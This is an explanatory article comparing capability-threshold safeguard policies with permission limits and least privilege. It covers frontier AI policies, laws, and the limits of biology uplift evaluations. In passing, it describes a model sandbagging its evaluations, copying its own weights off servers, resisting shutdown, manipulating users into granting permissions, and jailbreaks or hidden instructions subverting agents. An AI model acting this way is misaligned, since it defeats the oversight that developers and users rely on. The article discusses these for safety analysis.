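# AI safeguards triggered by capability thresholds and safeguards that hold at every capability level

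## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on an AI model's capability?

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes a stated harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Developers and governments can tie a safeguard to a capability threshold, a described level of ability, so that it starts only when tests or forecasts put a model at that level. They can also choose safeguards meant to protect equally well however capable the model is, such as withholding access to systems the model does not need. The threshold approach has named authors and published company policies, while the other has no founding document and has been put together from computer security, safety engineering and some recent writing on AI policy.

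Much of the debate concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the agents that developers build on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites or hand work to other agents.

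Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its servers so that the agent can fix bugs overnight. The company worries that the agent will delete the customer database or send customers' records to an outsider. Either could result from a mistake, from an attacker hiding instructions in a file the agent reads, or from the model pursuing its task in a way nobody wanted.

Under the threshold approach, the model's developer does most of the protective work before the company installs anything. The developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One might test whether the model can break into a well-defended network unaided. If the model falls well short, the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. If it succeeds or comes close, the developer must first add stronger ones, perhaps a monitor that halts suspicious commands from the agent or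 a restriction on who may use the model. The company then gets more protection from a more dangerous model, provided that the evaluation caught the ability and the added safeguards work. However, a model far below every published threshold can still delete a database, because those thresholds mostly concern catastrophes such as biological weapons.

Under the other approach, the company relies mainly on limiting the agent's permissions. A permission is the authority to do something, such as read a file or send a payment. The company gives the agent a login for a test copy of the software but not for the customer database. It keeps backups that the agent cannot alter, and it requires a person to approve any irreversible step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists measures of this kind: narrow credentials, permissions set for each tool, spending caps, dry runs,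 and human approval for irreversible actions.

The company can use these safeguards without knowing how good the model is at hacking. It must configure them carefully, since an administrator's password in a forgotten script could undo most of the protection. The safeguards also make the agent less useful, because it can't work on bugs that appear only with real customer data.

### When a safeguard applies, and whether it weakens

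The coding agent example makes it easy to confuse when a safeguard applies (to every model, or only after a trigger) with whether its protection weakens as models improve. A *permanent* safeguard applies to every model, regardless of evaluation results. A *capability-independent* safeguard provides protection against a stated harm that does not weaken as the model becomes more capable. A safeguard can have either property without the other.

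| | Protection weakens as models improve | Protection weakens little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Always in force** | Trained refusals: the model learns to decline harmful requests | A credential that nobody ever issues to the agent |
| **Starts at a threshold** | Misuse classifiers that a policy requires above a biology threshold | A cap on outgoing data that a policy requires above a threshold |

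Trained refusals are the most familiar case. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky described two ways around them. Users can find patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to break its own rules, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can undo the refusal training completely.

Neither weakness obviously gets worse as the model gets better, but each failure can do more harm. Suppose refusals fail once in a hundred attempts. That one failure gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine would if the model knows little biology, but it is a serious danger if the model can coach a novice through building a weapon. Refusals would therefore have to become more reliable to keep the risk steady. "Weakens" here means that a fixed safeguard protects less well against the risks of better models.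 It doesn't imply that overall protection has fallen, since developers keep improving refusals.

Misuse classifiers are separate programs that read a user's requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, built such classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, to meet a standard in its own threshold policy. It activated that standard for relevant models in May 2025. Unlike a refusal, a classifier does not depend on the main model's judgment, but it still has to recognize danger. A more capable model can probably do more with a project that its user has split into innocent-looking questions, and each miss does more harm, as with refusals. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarizes findings of the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards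 against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks.

By contrast, if the company never issues the agent a password for the customer database, the agent has no issued password to misuse, however skilled it is. But the definition judges a safeguard "against a stated harm", and if that harm is a leak of customer data, the agent's capability still matters. An agent that can find a flaw in the database software, or talk an employee into sharing a login, could get in another way. Withholding the password prevents the leak only if the other routes are closed too.

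A cap on outgoing data is an intermediate case. It would usually be meant to stop thieves, or the model itself, from copying the model's weights off the developer's servers. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap lets out one gigabyte per day, copying them takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. A more skilled thief might compress the file to a tenth of its size and finish in 100 days, so skill can speed up the theft but does not remove the limit. The same cap gives almost no protection to a password, which fits in a few bytes.

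The table's entries therefore depend on the harm in question and on the setting. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further, arguing that a safeguard is a property of the relationship between models, agents and environments, never of the model alone. On this account, designers calibrate each safeguard to the users they expect, usually humans, and it can fail when agents take their place. For example, a daily limit on requests may stop one person but barely slow a thousand agents with separate accounts, so protection can be lost even if no single model has become more capable.

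### Thresholds and the biosafety model

The threshold approach took its present form in September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* under its former name, ARC Evals. METR proposed that a developer's policy should state what level of capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. It asked for five components: limits on capability, the protections needed, evaluations to catch early warning signs, a planned response that could include a pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

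Anthropic published its own policy the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy was loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter handling rules for more dangerous biological materials. A system that only plays chess is at AI Safety Level 1. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker, and Anthropic placed its models of the time there. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined because it seemed too far off. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic described these levels as based on "a series of AI capability thresholds".

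The comparison with biosafety is helpful but imperfect. A laboratory that orders a known pathogen can usually look up the precautions, whereas a developer has to find out what a new model can do before knowing which level applies, and the answer can change when someone gives the model better tools. Anthropic contrasted the "relatively stable" biosafety system with the rapid revision that its own policy would need.

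In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023, describes an if-then commitment, also called a threshold-triggered commitment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

The main attraction of tying safeguards to capability is that people who disagree about AI risk can agree on the same rule. Those who expect dangerous models soon should expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is remote should expect to pay for little beyond testing. Developers apply strong safeguards only to models that need them, which matters if those safeguards are expensive or block legitimate uses. A stated threshold also gives a developer's security and safety teams something definite to prepare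 for, and a reason to finish in time, because the next model is delayed if they don't.

METR hoped that voluntary policies would give regulators practice with rules of this kind, but said that voluntary commitments would not be enough by themselves. The approach depends on evaluations that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and METR said in 2023 that it was not sure anyone could build them.

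### Least privilege, inherent safety and the idea of power

The other approach is much older than modern AI. In a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles for computers that many people share. One was least privilege: every program and every user should operate with only the permissions that the job requires. They valued it largely because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle never depended on a theory of how clever an attacker might be. (Their field also uses "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that grants access to an object. That sense has nothing to do with a model's ability.)

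Explosions led chemical engineers to a similar idea, which they call inherently safer design. In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the British engineer Trevor Kletz urged his industry to eliminate hazards where it could, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012).

Kletz's later review, *Inherently Safer Plants*, distinguishes inherent safety from two other kinds of protection. A water spray is active because someone or something must turn it on, and its valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn. Kletz also recommended using so little of a hazardous substance that it hardly matters if all of it escapes.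 For the coding agent, the equivalent is access so narrow that its complete misuse would do little harm. A monitor that must notice and halt a bad command is closer to the water spray. Kletz warned that inherently safer designs do not guarantee absolute safety.

These traditions lacked an account of why they should suit AI in particular. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied one in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They split "intelligence" into capability and power, and defined power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A simple script with administrator rights has far less capability than an excellent hacker locked in a room without a computer, but much more power. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) had already separated a system's capability from its control over its environment, but Narayanan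 and Kapoor based a policy argument on the distinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two causal steps. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so preventing a loss of control requires breaking one of these steps. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the systems' power, using least privilege, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it passes a safety limit.

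The main question is how far an AI system can use its capabilities to gain power. A system that can find a software flaw or persuade an administrator to grant more access could gain permissions that nobody meant it to have. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, the missing credential in the table protects less than it seems to.

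In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious case for the same measures. They distinguish a system's intrinsic factors, its capabilities and tendencies, from three extrinsic ones: its deployment context, its permissions, and the opportunities its environment offers for affecting the world. They argue that because researchers do not yet understand well how the intrinsic factors contribute to a loss of control, decision-makers should act now on the extrinsic factors, which they can already set. They add that these limits should account for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. They also expect capabilities to keep growing, and economic and strategic pressure to lead developers and users to grant AI systems broader permissions in higher-stakes settings.

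This approach is meant to protect even when nobody has measured the model correctly. The same restriction on the coding agent guards against an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instruction and a model with bad aims, and the company doesn't need to know in advance which it will face. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues place least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But a permission limit protects only where somebody controls what the system can reach. It does little about a chat model that explains to a user how to make a pathogen, because the answer itself is dangerous, and it does nothing once a thief runs a stolen copy of the weights on another computer.

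## How does a threshold-triggered commitment work?

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky's main worked example of a threshold-triggered commitment concerns a chat model that coaches a novice through making a pathogen, a danger that permission limits do little to reduce. The commitment can be stated in one sentence, but keeping it takes several steps. A developer has to describe how the harm could come about, decide what level of ability would make it a serious prospect, and find tests that serve as a proxy for that ability. Somebody then has to read the results, decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and hold it back if the safeguards aren't ready.

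OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes most of these steps in enough detail to follow each one. OpenAI first wrote the policy in 2023 and published this second version in April 2025.

### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each worrying ability, it writes a threat model describing who or what might cause such harm and how. It then tracks the ability closely only if the risk passes five checks. The path to harm must be plausible, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to build tests that closely follow the risk. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

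Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. Because a risk must be measurable to qualify, a danger that nobody knows how to test for can't get a threshold, however serious it might be. OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that do not yet meet its criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and promises research on them.

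Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release |
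| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | As for biology, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

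(A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and security controls to protect it from theft while OpenAI is still developing it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. In every category, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

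Unlike the other rows, the self-improvement row requires only security at High, because OpenAI treats that threshold mainly as a milestone by which preparations for Critical should be well advanced.

### Tests that stand in for the threshold

Nobody can test directly for most of these abilities. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment for biology, people with no relevant expertise would be given some time, money, basic equipment and the model, and asked to produce and release a weapon. Researchers would then see whether they did better than a group without the model. Researchers can't run that experiment, but they can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A cheaper option is to ask the model biology questions, and Karnofsky reported in 2024 that simple tests of this sort were the most common.

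A model that does badly on a simple test, such as a set of questions about virology, is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so a low score is decent evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a novice through months of failed laboratory work, and the model may have memorized similar questions from its training data. Once a model does well on the simple tests, the developer has to run more demanding ones or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

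OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the company wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. The biology tests follow a biological weapon through five stages, from idea to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

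A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and OpenAI aims to draw out as much ability as the attacker in its threat model could. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work over many steps). If OpenAI intended to release the weights, testers might also train the model further, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on the ability people may later draw out. If a model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging, OpenAI would look for an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

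This uncertainty is a reason to act before a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests put a model near the dangerous level. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "alert thresholds" for this purpose, which are scores at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. Suppose a score of 80 corresponds to real danger and scores have been rising by 10 points per round. The alert threshold then has to be no higher than 70, or 60 if the safeguards take two rounds to build. With a larger buffer, developers pay for safeguards on some models that never needed them, but a smaller one relies on progress staying steady.

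OpenAI's rule is looser. The company promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It gives the example of June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

### Who decides, and what happens if the safeguards are late

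Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff report the test results to the group, which weighs them alongside other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, so no score triggers anything by itself. The group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs more in-depth investigation. A second report, on safeguards, describes the ways severe harm could still occur, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

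The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board, so the people who can delay a release are also responsible for the company's revenue. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and that it is feasible. How the company now staffs this work is unclear to outsiders. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

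Which safeguards would be enough depends on the threat. Against a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the model's refusals withstand attack, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. Against a misaligned model, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, or that restricted permissions prevent it from causing the harm. A threshold policy can therefore rely on a capability-independent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, even though the model's capabilities determine when OpenAI must show that its protection is sufficient.

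If the safeguards for a High model are late, OpenAI must delay the release but can continue development. For a Critical model, it must stop development too. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what a Critical standard would require, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, having already found that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way.

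The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has the old categories and levels. OpenAI rated both new models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to the card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

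Under the 2025 text, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, because one company's safeguards achieve less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reserved the same right, one careless company could lower standards across the industry, with each of the others staying only slightly above it.

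### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, has thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In biology, the DeepMind level concerns substantial help to attackers with low or moderate resources. Despite its name, it is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one.

The Carnegie Endowment primer covers the first version, from 2024, in which Google left the safeguards for each level to be chosen case by case. If safeguards were late, Google would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, which meant it could continue without pausing.

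Later versions are more definite. For each level, Google DeepMind now recommends a grade of security against theft of the model's weights, with the strictest reserved for models that could automate AI research. The company prepares a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a level, and an internal governance body reviews the case. The third version, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, so two companies with similar models and methods disagreed about whether the same broad danger belonged in a threshold policy.

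### Compute, capability and estimated risk

Rules can also use triggers other than capability. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Other proposals would use an estimate of the risk itself.

| Trigger | What someone has to measure | How easy it is | How closely it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10^25 operations in the EU AI Act) | Operations used in training | Easy; the developer can work it out before training starts | Loosely; it leaves out what the model learned and how people will use it |
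| Capability | Performance on tests that stand in for a dangerous ability | Hard; it takes specialized tests and thorough elicitation | More closely; it leaves out who has access, what they want and which safeguards are in place |
| Estimated risk | The probability and severity of harm, with safeguards included | Very hard; there is little data on rare disasters | Directly, if the estimate is any good |

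By a common approximation, training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. Compute is a convenient first filter because it is easy to estimate, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

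An invented example shows why risk is much harder to estimate than capability. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1% chance of success, and an unprotected model would raise that chance to 3%. The model adds two successful attacks a year. If safeguards deny its help to nine in ten of these people, it adds 0.2. If only five people a year try, the same model with the same safeguards adds 0.01. The developer can learn something about the jump from 1% to 3% from a capability test, but not how many people will try, which nobody knows.

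Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a company should first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set its capability thresholds. It should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. This seems sensible, and it would at least require companies to explain why they set a threshold where they did.

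### What the law requires

Legislators have turned parts of this mechanism into law, mostly the parts about writing and publishing a policy. None of the main laws lists safeguards that a model must have once it reaches a given capability.

The EU AI Act comes nearest to regulating the substance of these commitments. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but can largely choose how to do so. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the Code, signatories define tiers of risk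 in terms of capability and plan safeguards to match. This gives the if-then structure a legal form, although the companies still set the thresholds themselves.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but sets no minimum for them, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

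In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation depends on what OpenAI had promised, so the group did not need to show that the models were dangerous.

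A promise that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce, because the company uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When it announced that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

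New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but as in California, they choose their own safeguards.

### How much the companies have promised

These laws rely heavily on the companies' own documents, so the contents of those documents matter. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published scores for the frameworks of 12 developers. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, and responds to risks, and who is in charge. They scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with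 quotations and reasons.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor already promises.

Some of the companies' lowest scores are in areas that a threshold-triggered commitment depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. For major steps such as pausing development, most use phrases like "may consider", and it is often unclear who has the final say. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a promise.

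The percentages measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its document requires. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so low scores for a young field are unsurprising. I would put more weight on the gap between 18% and 54% than on either number alone.

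### The case for thresholds

The best argument for thresholds starts from the burden that safeguards impose. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it watches. The company requires the system for training and testing with tools when a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. Extending it to every small model would cost a great deal and prevent little severe harm. OpenAI also warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's extra checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Such interruptions are hard to justify for users of a model that could not carry out a serious attack.

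Thresholds can also win votes from people who disagree about timing. One legislator may expect AI to give novices real help with weapons within two years, while another expects it in thirty. Both can back the same rule because it takes effect when AI reaches that capability, even if their forecasts are wrong.

A threshold-triggered commitment also affects how a company prepares. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level in time. It helps to settle the conditions for delay early, while nothing is at stake, because almost any delay looks hard to justify when a finished model is waiting and a competitor has just released one.

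Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top". If developers can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they have a commercial reason to become good at building those safeguards. This incentive is plausible, but it is strongest when customers, regulators and rivals can see whether a company has met its own conditions. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are too vague for outsiders to tell.

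## Can evaluations show whether a model has crossed a threshold?

A capability threshold describes what somebody could do with a model, but evaluators mostly measure how the model does on a test. Suppose a model beats most virologists on a set of questions about laboratory problems. To conclude that it could help a novice make a pathogen, an evaluator has to assume that the model would do as well on questions it has never seen, and that the novice would know what to ask, recognize a bad answer, and be able to do the lab work by hand. The evaluator also has to assume that the novice would have failed without the model. If a textbook or a video would have helped just as much, the model has added little to the danger.

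Evaluators can miss a capability that a model has, perhaps because they gave the model too little time or too few tools, or because they never tested the relevant skill. The developer then releases a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards. Evaluators can also report a capability that the model lacks, since a high score on a simple test is only weak evidence of danger. In that case, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and turns away people with legitimate questions.

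The same set of written questions may overstate how much a model would help a beginner with no lab experience and understate how much it would help a trained team that uses the model with good supporting software.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of its quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low. But those tests were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high, either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

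The width of the zone depends on the tests as well as the model. A model enters the zone when it passes the last test that a weak model would have failed. It leaves when someone finds good evidence that the danger is real, or a harder test that the model clearly fails. If the only harder test is a laboratory study that takes most of a year, several models can enter the zone before anyone learns whether the first was dangerous.

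Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting what it called an extensive trial in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle cells and chemicals), but found the results ambiguous too. It did not name the trial. The best match among published studies is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), where "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

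### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which could have hidden how much the models were able to help.

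The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which chemicals in the inventory they needed. The three central tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble two rings of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

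The main measure, which the researchers had registered before the trial began, was how many people completed all three central tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

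(The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI in fact made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

The first row doesn't rule out that the models helped, because a real effect could easily go unnoticed with only nine successes in all. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

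The researchers therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) from 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The people with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

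These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and that a very large effect on a typical task was unlikely. Even an exact measurement would not have settled whether a model had crossed a threshold such as OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which refers to "meaningful" help. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful, so one company could accept a factor of 1.4 as meaningful while another could require a factor of three.

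The trial may also have overestimated or underestimated the real-world effect. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project, so it can't show that any of them could have completed the whole process outside the trial. But many participants got less out of the models than they might have. Two in five never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and participants' only training was a four-hour introduction to using AI. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, in which people have better tools or more skill at getting help from AI.

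For someone who has to decide about a new model, the bigger difficulty is timing. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants were still working in the lab, and the researchers added both models to the trial. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, the developers had already replaced the models it tested, and Anthropic was assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6.

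Faster studies give a different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved entirely at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

The two studies are compatible, because knowing how to fix a failed experiment is different from fixing it. But a developer with only the computer-based result would probably conclude that its model gives novices a lot of help, while one with only the laboratory result might conclude that it gives them little. Tracking progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, can help researchers get more from the slower laboratory studies, because they can learn something from participants who never finish.

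### How a model can cross a threshold after its test

Under-elicitation, where testers draw out less than a model's full ability, is hard to avoid because users keep finding new ways to work with a model after release.

*Position: Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that non-model gains are making testing before release a weaker basis for safety. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines these gains as improvements that are independent of advances in the base model, and describes three main kinds.

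*Inference gain* comes from using more computation while the model is working, such as by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, or software that coordinates several copies. Goemans and colleagues also include further training for a narrow purpose in this category, so some systems gains change the model itself. *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

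They expect other sources to matter later, including robots that let a model act physically, models that keep learning while people use them, and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems.

A model can cross a threshold without any new training. Suppose a company sets its threshold at breaking into a certain kind of network at least half the time. Testers let the model try once on each of many practice networks, and it succeeds on 5% of them. The company concludes that the model is far below the threshold.

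If an attacker runs the tested model 20 times against one network after release, and each run has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 runs, it is about 95%. Someone might then publish a better scaffold that raises the success rate of a single run to 15% without changing the model's weights, and five runs would be enough to pass 50%.

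This example assumes that failed attempts do not alert the defenders and that an attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked. The second assumption is often reasonable in hacking, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In biology, checking one attempt may take days of laboratory work, so generating a hundred different protocols helps much less. Real runs also tend to fail for the same reasons, so repetition helps less than the formula implies. A careful tester would allow for repeated attempts, but could not test a scaffold that nobody has written yet.

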